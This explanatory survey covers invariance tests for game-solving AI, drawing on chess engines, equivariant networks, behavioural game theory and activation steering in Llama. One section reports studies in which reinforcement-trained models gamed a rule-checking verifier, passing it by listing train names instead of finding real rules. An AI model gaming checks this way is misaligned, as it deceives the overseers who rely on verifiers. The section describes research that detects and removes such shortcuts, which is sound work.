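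The same paper describes a network that passes invariance tests but can still play badly. Marris and colleagues trained their solver on 8×8 games and tried it on other sizes. They scored each answer by its distance from a coarse correlated equilibrium, a relative of Nash equilibrium in which a mediator may coordinate the players' actions. On 8×8 games the distance was 0.016, compared with 1.00 for an even mix, and on larger games it was zero to four decimal places. On 4×4 games it was 4.44, about four times the even mix's 1.10. By design, the solver is guaranteed to respect all the symmetries at every size, so it would have passed invariance tests on 4×4 games.

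### Learning the symmetry without learning the task

Language models have no such guarantee. They need word order to read, so they have to learn that the order of rows in a payoff table is irrelevant. Research on molecules suggests that a network can learn a symmetry much sooner than it learns its main task, so a language model might learn to ignore row order before it learns to solve games. In that case, passing would not be good evidence that it can solve them.

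Shen, Nowara and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of Learning 3D-Rotational Equivariance*, trained three kinds of network to predict the forces on atoms, to generate protein structures and to clean up noisy images of molecules. The networks' designs did not guarantee that their output would rotate with the molecule. To measure how well they had learned this, Shen and colleagues turned the predictions back, as Domina and colleagues did, and split the squared error into two parts:

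total error = error of the average prediction + spread of the predictions around that average

The second part, the rotation error, fell to 2% or less of the total within 1,000 to 10,000 training steps. It started at about 80% in the network that cleaned up noisy images. In the force-predicting network, it reached 0.1% a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, and it fell just as fast with only 500 training examples.

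Shen and colleagues attribute the speed to the shape of the two learning problems. Training moves a network's weights downhill on a surface whose height is the error. This surface was much smoother for the rotation part of the error than for the main part, and a standard measure of how hard it is to descend was 10 to 1,000 times lower. After the first drop, the rotation part's share of the error often rose again, to between 5% and 10% in the image network, because the main error kept falling while the rotation error leveled off. Early in training, then, the networks respected rotation almost perfectly but still had much to learn about molecules.

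The same split works for games, because Shen and colleagues extend it to any convex measure of error and exploitability is convex: averaging several answers never gives a higher exploitability than the answers have on average. The share of a model's exploitability that comes from the order of the actions is

(average exploitability over all orders − exploitability of the averaged answer) / average exploitability

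Averaging the always-first model's answers over the action orders removes 100% of its exploitability in matching pennies. In the worked example, averaging removes 71%, because the model's exploitability averages 3.5 over the four orders and the averaged answer has an exploitability of 1. For the even mix, averaging removes 0% in any game, however exploitable the mix is.

The molecular result probably applies best to reordering. Shen and colleagues rotated their training examples at random, and training on random payoff tables has a similar effect, as discussed in an earlier section. Nie and colleagues' model may therefore have learned invariance to reordering well before the end of its 2,000 training steps. Measuring the invariance error and success rate at several points during training would show whether it did.

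The comparison is weaker for shifts and scaling. Shen and colleagues warn that other symmetries may be easier or harder to learn than rotation. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) reports that ordinary transformers, the type of network behind language models, learn some symmetries from limited data more efficiently than others, and that moving, rotating and resizing are among the easy ones. Shifting payoffs is a kind of moving and scaling them is a kind of resizing, but a language model receives payoffs as text. Adding 1 to a payoff of 9 changes one digit into two, which is very different from moving a shape a short distance.

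*Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) gives a more direct mathematical result for simplified transformers. If the labels in a task are interchangeable and the starting weights treat them alike, an idealized form of training keeps the network's predictions invariant to relabeling throughout, including at the first step, before the network has learned anything. The paper also notes that this constraint doesn't determine which symmetry-compatible weights result from training.

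### Where a learned symmetry stops

A model that has learned a symmetry on one kind of example may also fail to apply it to another. In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) trained three standard image networks on handwritten digits rotated to several angles. The training images covered every angle for nine of the ten digits but left out the upright images of the remaining digit. With eight angles, the networks recognized new images at familiar angles almost as well as their training images, but did considerably worse on the missing upright ones. Training for more than 1,000 passes over the data made no difference.

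Accuracy on the missing images did rise as Perin and Deny added more angles, but gradually, with no point at which the networks seemed to grasp rotation in general. Their theory explains why. It treats a network as infinitely wide, which turns training into a comparison of each new image with the training images through a fixed measure of similarity. Take two digits, each rotated through a full circle, and remove one image. If the correct label is +1 or −1, the prediction error for the missing image is approximately

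error = (1/λ_N) / average of (1/λ)

The λ's describe how strongly the similarity measure responds to patterns of different frequencies around the circle. λ_N belongs to the fastest pattern, which alternates between the two digits from one image to the next and so matches the correct labels. The error is small if the digits look very different, because λ_N is then large. It is also small if the images are close together around the circle, because many of the other λ's are then tiny, which makes the average in the denominator large. Both conditions depend on whether the missing image resembles its neighbors. Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for extending a symmetry to partly observed classes unless the network's design includes it.

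A language model could face the same problem if it had seen random payoff tables in every order but the prisoner's dilemma almost always with cooperation listed first. A low error on the random tables would then be weak evidence of how it handles a reordered prisoner's dilemma. This is only an analogy, because the theory assumes that the similarity measure stays fixed during training. Perin and Deny can't rule out that networks whose internal features change could learn to generalize a symmetry. They also suggest that language models might use what people have written about symmetries. Text can state that the order of the rows doesn't matter, which a network trained only on digits has no way to learn from its data. Researchers should still run the invariance test on the kind of game they want to draw conclusions about.

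### Shortcuts that a change of names exposes

Invariance tests are still useful because they can catch a model that has learned to satisfy a check without doing the task. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) showed this with puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes several trains and their cars, states which trains go east, and asks for a short logical rule that explains the difference, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". An ordinary checker applies the rule to the same trains and accepts it if all the labels are right, so it also accepts a plain list such as "train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east", and so on.

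Helff and colleagues call their remedy isomorphic perturbation testing. They check the model's answer on the original puzzle and again on a copy in which the trains and cars have new names but the same colors, loads and other features. A real rule still works on the copy, but a list of train names fails because the copy contains no "train 0". The model answers only once, so sampling noise can't create a difference between the two checks.

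The benchmark has 1,000 puzzles, 250 in each of four difficulty tiers. A shortcut is an answer that passes the first check and fails the second.

| Model | Hardest tier: real rules (%) | Hardest tier: shortcuts | All tiers: shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 44 | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 23 | 18 | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 8 | 0 | 0 |
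| GPT-5 nano | 3 | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | 2 | 7 | 13 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 2 | 0 | 0 |

On the hardest puzzles, the ordinary checker would have given GPT-5 nano a score of about 77%, although the model found a real rule in only 3% of cases. Some answers were lists of the eastbound trains written in the form of a rule. In one, GPT-5 wrote that a train goes east if it has car 0_1 or any of several other named cars, which only identifies the trains one by one.

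Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a model's answers during training and rewards the ones that pass. The models without this training, including GPT-4o and three Ministral models, took no shortcuts. But the comparison is less clear than they suggest, because they had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and OLMo-3 32B, which had this training, took no shortcuts either. OLMo-3.1, which had more of this training, took 13.

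Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, rewarding one with the ordinary checker and the other with the renaming checker. The first copy's scores on the original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250 and then separated. By the end, the gap was about 3.5 points out of a maximum reward of 10. The second copy's gap stayed near zero. An invariance test can therefore remove a shortcut during training as well as detect one afterward, at least for this model and this kind of puzzle.

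The test works so well because the shortcut depended on the trains' names, which the test changed. A list that identified each train by a full description of its cars would still pass after the renaming, just as maximin passes after a reordering. The researcher also has to know which names are safe to change. Helff and colleagues renamed the trains but kept the word "red". *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) points out, for a different set of tasks, that a relabeling creates a new task if it breaks fixed associations between words.

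The nearest equivalent for games would be to ask a model for a short program that computes a strategy, then run it on the original and changed tables. Like the train test, this would remove sampling noise from the comparison.

### Adding accuracy and a negative control

Helff and colleagues' test also gives no credit for answers that are consistently wrong. The answer "Every train goes east" stays the same under any renaming, but it fails the test's first check. For the same reason, each invariance test on games should come with a measure of accuracy and a negative control.

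Accuracy is informative only on games that simple rules can't solve. When Nie and colleagues drew payoffs from a bell curve, the even mix solved 33% of 8×8 games, 63% of 12×12 games and all 30 of the 20×20 games. In a large table, the high and low payoffs in each row roughly cancel, so no row does much better than another against an even mix. A bell curve also produces a few extreme payoffs, which widen the payoff range, so any remaining exploitability counts for less. With whole numbers from −9 to 9, where extreme payoffs are as common as any others, the even mix solved only 10% of 20×20 games. Researchers should therefore report the scores of the even mix and maximin next to the model's.

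A negative control also needs checking. Multiplying all the payoffs by −1 would not work on the worked example, because it leaves the equilibrium unchanged.

In the worked example, the invariance test swaps the rows, doubles the payoffs and adds 5, which gives [[1, 7], [11, 3]]. Once the swap is undone, the row player should still use (3/7, 4/7). The negative control raises the payoff in row 2, column 2 of the original table from 1 to 9, which gives [[3, −1], [−2, 9]]. The equilibrium moves to (11/15, 4/15) for the row player and (2/3, 1/3) for the column player.

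Five players take the test. One of them, the recaller, has stored the original game's solution and gives it for any table that looks related to that game, with the actions correctly matched. The two middle columns give the row player's strategy distance.

| Player | Reward, original game | Distance after the harmless change | Distance after the control | Reward, control game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
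| Solver | 1.00 | 0 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Even mix | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.86 |
| Maximin | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Always first | 0.60 | 2 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Recaller | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0.74 |

Only the always-first player fails the invariance test. Accuracy on the original game separates the solver from the even mix and maximin. The recaller matches the solver on both tests, and only the control separates them, because the recaller's old answer earns 0.74 there. The harmless change alters all four numbers in the table and the control alters only one, so a model that reacts to how different a table looks will tend to change its answer more after the harmless change, when it should do the opposite.

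One control still isn't enough, because a player could pass everything in the table by knowing only how to make the opponent's two actions equally good, which solves this example. Raising the payoff in row 1, column 2 from −1 to 2 gives [[3, 2], [−2, 1]]. Row 1 is now better whatever the column player does, so the row player should always choose row 1 and the column player column 2. The equal-payoff calculation instead gives row 1 a probability of 3/4 and column 1 a probability of −1/4. About two-thirds of random 2×2 games have a saddle point like this one, so a player who knew only that calculation would fail on most of them.

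## Why a competent player may fail

The even mix and maximin pass invariance tests without solving the game. Conversely, a player can be good at a game, or even solve it exactly, and answer two versions of it differently. It may compute approximately, with errors that depend on how the game is written. It may also have several correct answers to choose from, or have a goal that the payoff table leaves out.

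### Symmetry errors in chess engines

Rotating or reflecting a chess position with no pawns or castling rights doesn't change who should win, because the remaining rules treat every direction of the board alike. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) used this symmetry in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* to test Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that plays far better than any human. Leela rates a position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win) by combining a neural network with a search through possible continuations.

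Fluri and colleagues generated 200,000 positions in which both sides had the same four pieces and no pawns. They applied seven rotations and reflections to each and recorded the largest difference between the ratings. They also took 400,000 positions from master games and exchanged the two players' pieces, which should leave the rating of the player to move unchanged. For comparison, they ran both tests on the engine Stockfish, with its search set so that it scored about half the points against Leela. The table gives the percentage of positions where the ratings differed by more than each amount.

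| Program and change | More than 0.05 | More than 0.1 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela, board rotated or reflected | 20.2 | 6.1 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| Leela, players exchanged | 0.4 | 0.07 | 0.01 | under 0.01 |
| Stockfish, board rotated or reflected | 7.5 | 5.6 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Stockfish, players exchanged | 25.0 | 15.3 | 4.7 | 0.9 |

Leela's errors are mostly small, but a few are severe. In the worst examples Fluri and colleagues show, rotating or mirroring the position changed Leela's estimate of a player's chance of winning by up to 69 percentage points. Sampling noise can't explain this, because the researchers ran Leela in a nearly deterministic mode.

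The two programs were equally strong but had trouble with different symmetries, so we can't predict from a program's strength which invariance tests it will pass. Stockfish rates a win as certain sooner than Leela does, which inflates its differences, so the sizes aren't directly comparable. But at the 0.05 threshold, Leela fails far more often when the board is rotated, and Stockfish when the players swap sides.

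More computation reduces these failures, but slowly. Fluri and colleagues measured this with a related check, in which they played the move Leela recommended and tested whether its rating of the position stayed about the same. The rating changed by more than 0.1 in 32.9% of positions when Leela searched a single node, in 2.6% with 400 nodes and in 0.5% with 3,200. The eightfold increase from 400 to 3,200 nodes reduced failures only three- to sevenfold, depending on how large a change counted as a failure.

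How often a player fails also depends on how the test positions are chosen. Fluri and colleagues used an algorithm that evolves positions to make the ratings disagree, and it found differences above 0.75 up to nine times as often as random sampling did. An average over random games can therefore make a player look more reliable than it would be against an opponent looking for its mistakes.

### Why Stockfish depends on the order of moves

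In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues traced Stockfish's symmetry errors to their cause. They reproduced the many violations that an earlier study had found when Stockfish searched only 10 half-moves ahead, then varied the search depth, the positions and the version of Stockfish.

Martin and colleagues give an example from a game by Magnus Carlsen. At a depth of 20, Stockfish gave one side an advantage of 0.66 pawns, but when the players changed places it gave the same side 2.17. From depth 25 to depth 30, the two evaluations agreed. They also ran Stockfish on 200 realistic positions for up to 15 minutes each, and in every position the violations stopped beyond some depth.

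The cause is the order in which Stockfish considers the legal moves. It can't examine every line, so it uses what it finds in the first moves to decide which later ones to skip. Turning the board changes the order, so Stockfish explores different lines. Martin and colleagues edited the code so that both versions of a position used corresponding orders. At depth 10, this removed 95% of the differences on random positions and about two-thirds of those on positions from real games. At depth 20, it removed at most a tenth of the differences, but made about half negligible.

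They call this "a feature, not a bug", because making the order invariant would slow the program down without making it play better. An approximate method can be more efficient if it is allowed to depend somewhat on how the game is presented.

Deeper search reduced violations on positions from real games. On the original study's mixture of random positions, endgames and puzzles, however, searching deeper than 10 half-moves raised the rate of violations by about 7 percentage points on average when the players changed places.

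### Language models and a rotated board

Language models do much worse on the same kind of test. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) asked six models to evaluate 500 pawnless positions before and after a 180-degree rotation. It counted a pair as consistent if the two scores were within 300 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) of each other, roughly the value of a knight. Grok 4.1 Fast did best, with 10.6% of pairs consistent, and DeepSeek Chat did worst, with 1.6%. The study first appeared in December 2025, so these models are now a year old.

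The average gap between the two scores was 2,531 centipawns for GPT-5.1 and 627 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which makes Claude look four times as stable largely because more of GPT-5.1's failures count towards the average. The average covers only pairs where both answers were ordinary scores. GPT-5.1 gave 366 such pairs, of which 352 were inconsistent, while Claude gave 48. Most of Claude's other pairs were left out because at least one answer was a forced checkmate.

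Many of the failures began with misreading the board. The models declined to score 1,367 rotated positions, compared with 355 of the originals, usually on the grounds that the position was illegal. In 818 cases the stated reason was that one side had more than one king, although every position had exactly one king of each color. Hu and colleagues suspect that the models are used to positions written with Black's pieces first and White's last, an order that the rotation reverses.

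A model might misread a reordered payoff table. A researcher can check this by asking the model what the row player receives in a particular cell. If it answers incorrectly, its invariance test result is weak evidence about whether it could solve the game.

The study is weaker evidence than the Leela results that a *competent* player can fail. Even on the original positions, the models' scores differed from Stockfish's by an average of 453 to 1,340 centipawns, so none evaluated these positions well. On four other changes, such as mirroring the board or describing it in words, the models ranked in the same order for stability as for accuracy, except that the top two were reversed. Five of the six models answered without reasoning, and Hu and colleagues asked about each position only once, so there is no noise floor. In 223 pairs, the original position allowed castling but the rotated one didn't,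 so those pairs are only approximately equivalent.

### Exact solvers that depend on order

A solver that makes no errors can still fail an invariance test if the order of the actions determines which equilibrium it returns, as the game with two identical rows showed. The Lemke–Howson algorithm, a standard method from 1964, works this way. *Finding Nash Equilibria of Two-Player Games* (2021) describes how the user picks a label, which stands for one action of one player, and the algorithm follows a path from that label to an equilibrium.

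Suppose two players in a small game want to match, and matching on A is better for both than matching on B. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays A | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Row plays B | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

A program that always starts from the first row starts from A when A is listed first. Each player's best reply to A is A, so the program stops with both players choosing A. If the rows are swapped, the program starts from B. Each player's best reply to B is B, so it stops with both players choosing B.

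Neither player can gain by deviating from either answer, so exploitability is zero both times, and so is the reward difference. Yet once the swap is undone, the row player's strategy has changed from (1, 0) to (0, 1), a strategy distance of 2, the maximum. The column player's strategy has changed by the same distance, although the swap did not reorder the columns.

In a third equilibrium, each player chooses A one time in three. The algorithm can't find this equilibrium from any of the four possible starting actions. *Enumerating the Nash equilibria of rank 1-games* (2007) gives another game where the algorithm reaches only two of the three equilibria. A researcher therefore can't collect all the acceptable answers by repeatedly reordering a game and rerunning the algorithm, and needs a method that lists every equilibrium.

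In this example the dependence on order is also a defect, because it leaves each player one point worse off. A rule that chose the equilibrium with the highest total payoff would return A both times and pass the test.

### What an equivariant solver gives up

That rule works only because the two matches have different payoffs. If both had a payoff of 1, nothing in the table would distinguish A from B, and a solver that respected every reordering would have to mix evenly, as in Nash's example from an earlier section. Duan and colleagues calculate how large the resulting loss in payoff can be.

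Suppose that N players each have M interchangeable actions and are paid only if they all choose the same one. An equivariant solver has to give every action a probability of 1/M. Whatever the first player picks, each of the others picks the same with probability 1/M, so they all match with probability

1 / M^(N−1)

With five actions, players who always take the first action always match, whereas two players choosing uniformly at random match 20% of the time and three match 4% of the time. Duan and colleagues prove that no game is worse than this for the best equivariant predictor, as long as its answers don't have to be exact equilibria.

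If they do have to be exact, nearly everything can be lost. This is Duan and colleagues' example, with a small number in it set to 0.01:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0.51 |
| Row 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0.51 |
| Row 3 | 0.51, 0 | 0.51, 0 | 0.01, 0.01 |

Swapping rows 1 and 2 together with columns 1 and 2 leaves the table as it was, so an equivariant solver has to give columns 1 and 2 the same probability, q. Row 1 then earns q on average, and so does row 2. Row 3 earns

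0.51 × 2q + 0.01 × (1 − 2q) = q + 0.01

which is better by 0.01 whatever q is. The row player must therefore choose row 3, and by the same argument the column player must choose column 3. Each gets 0.01. Two players who both took their first action would get 1 each, and neither could gain by deviating.

The loss arises because the players choose independently. Duan and colleagues prove that it disappears when a mediator can advise them. The mediator tosses a coin to decide whether to tell both players to use their first action or both to use their second. This favors neither action and still produces a match.

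In a game where the players want to match each other's actions, requiring equivariance may force them to play badly. Zero-sum games don't have this problem, because all their equilibria have the same value, so it is fair to require equivariance there.

### Labels as focal points

People often match in such games by using information that isn't in the payoffs. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that they look for a focal point, an option that stands out and that each player expects the other to notice. When he asked 42 people to name heads or tails and try to match a partner, 36 said heads. Two people from that group would match about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for two players who ignored the names.

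If a researcher swapped the names of the two actions, most of these people would change their action. A strict invariance test would count that as an error, even though they succeed because they follow the label.

Listing order can serve as a focal point too. Two copies of a model that both take the first-listed action will always match if they see the same list and never match if one copy's list is reversed. The habit therefore makes sense only when the player has reason to think the other sees the actions in the same order.

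### Payoffs that are not the whole utility

Payoff shifts and payoff scaling are harmless only if the payoffs are utilities, and amounts of money usually aren't. In *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002) designed a game to show the difference between money and utility.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Up | 200, 160 | 160, 10 |
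| Row plays Down | 370, 200 | 10, 370 |

Up and Left are safe because they pay either 160 or 200, while Down and Right pay either 370 or 10. If the amounts were utilities, then in equilibrium the row player would choose Up 53% of the time and the column player would choose Right 53% of the time. Goeree and colleagues ran six sessions with 10 to 12 people in each. The row players chose Up 47% of the time. The column players chose Right only 35% of the time, and they preferred Left in every session.

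Goeree and colleagues explain this by risk aversion. A risk-averse player values each extra dollar less than the one before, so 370 is worth less than 37 times as much as 10. They model the utility of an amount x as x^(1−r), where r = 0 means no risk aversion, and estimate r at 0.44 for this game. Data from two other sets of experiments gave 0.42 and 0.43. The 0.42 came from experiments by the economist Jack Ochs, who paid players in lottery tickets for a cash prize. In theory this procedure removes risk aversion, but the estimate suggests that it didn't. So even a careful experimenter can't simply declare that the payoff numbers are utilities.

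Rounding r to 0.5 turns the utility into a square root and makes the effect easy to calculate. If R is the probability of Right, the row player is indifferent between Up and Down when

√200 × (1 − R) + √160 × R = √370 × (1 − R) + √10 × R

which gives R = 0.35, the same as the observed share. (The model does less well for the row player, whom it predicts to choose Up 35% of the time. Goeree and colleagues get closer by adding random errors.)

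Multiplying every payoff by 10 multiplies all the square roots by √10, so R stays at 35%. Adding 1,000 to every payoff raises R to 51%, because the square root function is nearly linear between 1,010 and 1,370, so a player guaranteed that much has little reason to be cautious. This player passes the scaling test but fails the shift test, even though it plays the exact equilibrium in both, given how it values the payoffs.

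A shift can also turn gains into losses. According to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, people judge an outcome against a reference point, and a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size. Suppose that a loss counts double. A safe action yields 2, and a risky one yields 5 or 0 with equal probability, depending on the opponent's move. The risky action is better, since it averages 2.5. If 2 is subtracted from every payoff, the safe action yields 0 and the risky one 3 or −2. The loss now counts as −4, so the risky action is worth (3 − 4)/2 = −0.5 and the player switches to the safe one.

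How far caution excuses a language model's failure depends on the prompt. Nobody pays the model, and an instruction to maximize its average points gives it no reason to be cautious. But if the prompt describes a participant in an experiment who can win dollars, the model may be predicting what that person would do, and a cautious answer could be a good prediction.

### Noisy players and the size of the stakes

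Scaling can affect a player with no particular attitude to money if the player makes random errors. The usual model is the logit quantal response, which *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) uses among its models of human play. Such a player chooses better actions more often, but not always. If action i has an average payoff of uᵢ, then

probability of action i = exp(λuᵢ) / Σₖ exp(λuₖ)

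The number λ is the player's precision. When λ = 0, the player chooses at random, and when λ is large, the player almost always picks the best action.

Adding c to every payoff multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by exp(λc), which cancels. Multiplying every payoff by s has the same effect as multiplying λ by s. A noisy player therefore ignores a shift but becomes more precise when the payoffs are scaled up. The player from an earlier section who chooses actions in proportion to their payoffs shows the opposite pattern. The table shows how often each player picks the better of two actions, with λ = 0.5 for the logit player.

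| Payoffs | Logit player | Proportional player |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 73% | 75% |
| 13 and 11 (shifted) | 73% | 54% |
| 30 and 10 (multiplied by 10) | over 99.9% | 75% |
| 0.3 and 0.1 (multiplied by 0.1) | 52% | 75% |

When both players are noisy, each must also respond to the other's errors. Two strategies that are logit responses to each other form a quantal response equilibrium. For the worked example from the earlier sections, [[3, −1], [−2, 1]], with λ = 1, the equilibrium changes with the payoff scale as follows.

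| Payoffs multiplied by | Row 1 | Column 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 53% | 48% |
| 1 | 54% | 31% |
| 10 | 44% | 28% |
| Nash equilibrium | 43% | 29% |

Both players choose almost at random at the smallest scale and are close to the Nash equilibrium at the largest. At the original scale, the row player still chooses row 1 more often than in equilibrium. This is reasonable because the column player chooses column 1 slightly more often than in equilibrium, and row 1 does well against that.

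Noise of this kind helps to explain why people, like the models in Foster's experiment, choose an action more often when its own prize rises, even if their equilibrium strategy is still to choose each action half the time. The logit model predicts this increase in Ochs's version of matching pennies but overestimates its size. Goeree and colleagues correct the overestimate by adding risk aversion.

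The evidence that people become more precise as the stakes grow is weaker. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber tested this prediction in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games* (2000) and found little support for it. The model fitted better when they allowed for differences between people. So a language model whose play changes when payoffs are rescaled isn't necessarily behaving like a person.

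People do respond to other changes that shouldn't matter in theory. In *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, Goeree and Holt studied a series of games, including the one Foster adapted, and found that altering one payoff substantially changed behavior that theory predicted would stay the same. These alterations didn't shift or rescale the whole payoff table, so the results don't measure invariance in the sense used here. But they show that ordinary, reasonably capable players depart from the equilibrium for reasons unrelated to labels or number formats.

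The players in this section would leave different traces in a test that reports each change separately:

| Player | Reordering | Payoff shift | Payoff scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver that starts from the first row, in the matching game | Changes | Same | Same |
| Risk-averse player with square-root utility | Same | Changes | Same |
| Logit player | Same | Same | Changes |

A single figure that combines shifts and scalings, such as the one Nie and colleagues report, can't distinguish the last two players. Some results, such as the dip in Grok's cooperation at a single payoff scale, fit none of these players.

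### Which failures count against computation

These cases suggest that a failure counts against the claim that a model computes the solution when all three of the following conditions hold, though no single source states them together. First, the game has only one equilibrium, so there is no tie that listing order or a focal point could break. Second, the prompt explicitly tells the model to compute the equilibrium and to treat the numbers as utilities, so the model has no reason to bring in risk attitudes or a dislike of losses. Third, the error is larger than sampling noise would explain.

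Few of the experiments meet all three conditions. Han and colleagues checked their results against chance and used a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, which has only one equilibrium outcome. But they gave the models personas and asked for low penalties rather than an equilibrium, so their results don't show that the models would fail to find the equilibrium if asked. Nie and colleagues did ask for equilibria, in random zero-sum games that mostly have just one, but they report no noise floor.

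A strategy distance should be reported together with the reward, because Nie and colleagues prove that a solver's answer can change abruptly at a near-tie while exploitability changes smoothly.

Leela would fail even with all three conditions met, although it clearly computes its answers. Every chess position has one correct value, Leela's task is to estimate it, and its ratings hardly vary between runs. A failure under these conditions therefore shows that presentation influences the answer and rules out an exact solver, but not an approximate one. To tell an approximate solver from a player with a fixed habit, a researcher can repeat the test with more computation, such as longer reasoning. Leela's inconsistencies become rarer as it searches more, whereas a player that always takes the first action would keep failing at the same rate. Longer reasoning may not help, however, since it greatly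 strengthened Nemotron's position bias in Foster's experiment.

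## What evidence from inside the model adds

Pure maximin and an exact solver can both pass an invariance test, although they do different calculations. Researchers who have a model's weights can record and change every number in its calculation, which they can use to try to tell such methods apart. So far, this work has revealed more about why models play badly than about how a model might solve a game.

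### A direction that controls cooperation

In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had four open models play a 50-round prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets nothing. When the models had to answer with a single word, the three larger ones always cooperated with a copy of themselves. The smallest, Llama-3-8B, defected 98% of the time.

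Lekeas and Stamatopoulos used the logit lens to see how Llama-3-8B arrives at its choice. A language model processes its prompt in a series of layers, and Llama-3-8B has 32. Each layer adds to the values in a long list of numbers, the activations, and after the last layer a fixed formula turns the list into a probability for every possible next token. The logit lens applies this formula after every layer. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos kept only the probabilities of "Cooperate" and "Defect" and rescaled them to sum to 1.

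"Defect" is more likely for the first three-quarters of the layers. The probability of "Cooperate" then climbs to 95% just before the last layer, which lowers it to 39%. In Llama-3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, it peaks at 97% and ends at 82% and 59%, respectively. The intermediate figures need some caution because the formula is designed for the output of the last layer.

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos's own results contradict their claim that these final values rank the three models by how much they cooperate when they reason before answering. Llama-3-70B has the highest final value, but after reasoning its distance from equilibrium was 0.00, which in this game means almost constant defection. The final values do match the one-word answers, since only the model that ended below 50% defected, but three models are not much evidence.

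The logit lens only reads activations, so the researchers also changed them. They found a direction by subtracting the average activations for one set of prompts from those for a contrasting set, then steered the model by adding a multiple of this direction to its activations. Subtracting 5 times the direction raised the probability of defecting from 61% to over 99%, and adding 15 times the direction raised the probability of cooperating to 97%. When the steering was strong, however, the model's text broke down into repetition.

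Clamping is more precise. It changes one layer, at the last token of the prompt, and sets the amount of the direction to a chosen value c:

h′ = h − (h·v)v + cv

Here h is the list of activations and v is the direction, scaled to length 1. The formula replaces whatever amount of v the activations contained with the amount c. As c rose from −30 to 30, the probability of cooperating rose at each of the 20 values tested, from 0% to 93%, and the text stayed fluent.

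Clamping shows that a researcher can control the model's choice through this direction, but it is weaker evidence that the model normally uses it. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos repeated the procedure on three new sets of prompts, the three resulting directions were nearly identical to one another but at right angles to the original. Clamping along these never raised cooperation above 51%, so they conclude that the original direction is special. But clamping along random directions also had large effects. Between c = −30 and c = 30, cooperation fell from 79% to 11% along one random direction and from 86% to 4% along another. They call these effects erratic and inconsistent in sign, but the sign of a random direction is arbitrary. The original direction may still stand out because cooperation changes smoothly along it, but they report only the two end values for the random directions.

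The direction also probably doesn't represent cooperation in general. In Stag Hunt, steering the same way made the model choose hare, the safe but uncooperative action, more often. In matching pennies, steering had no reliable effect.

### Passing a scaling test because of a word

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos then changed the prompt in stages, and each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it. The figures are cooperation rates in percent.

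| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| No statement of the equilibrium | 3 | 100 | 100 | 91 |
| No name for the game | 51 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Payoffs doubled and increased by 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 |
| Actions renamed Circle and Square | 72 | 52 | 36 | 47 |

The three larger models do very well on the payoff test. When the payoffs are doubled and increased by 1, so that 3, 1, 5 and 0 become 7, 3, 11 and 1, two of the models still cooperate in every round and the third does so in 89%. Yet cooperating earns less than defecting whatever the other player does. When "Circle" and "Square" replace "Cooperate" and "Defect", the models cooperate in around half of the rounds or fewer. A model can therefore pass a test of shifting and scaling because it responds to a word that the test doesn't change.

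The logit lens shows a similar pattern in Llama-3-8B. In all four prompts with the original words, the probability of the cooperative action rises in the late layers and peaks between 93% and 95%. With Circle and Square, it peaks at layer 8 and then falls to 15%.

Llama-3-8B's behavior doesn't fit this account so neatly. Its cooperation rate jumped when the game lost its name, while its lens readings hardly changed, so the internal signal can't explain the jump. The prompts for the lens differed from those for the games, which may be part of the reason. They asked for reasoning first, left out the usual chat format and included an invented history in which both players had always defected. (The further rise from 51% to 100% after rescaling isn't a clear failure of invariance, because results without the name varied greatly between runs. At temperature zero, the model cooperated in every round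 both before and after rescaling.)

Renaming the actions would have shown that the words had an effect, without access to the activations. The activations also show that this effect appears late in the calculation. In Llama-3-8B before instruction tuning, the lens reading for cooperation rose to about 99% and stayed high, so the model probably learned the association from ordinary text.

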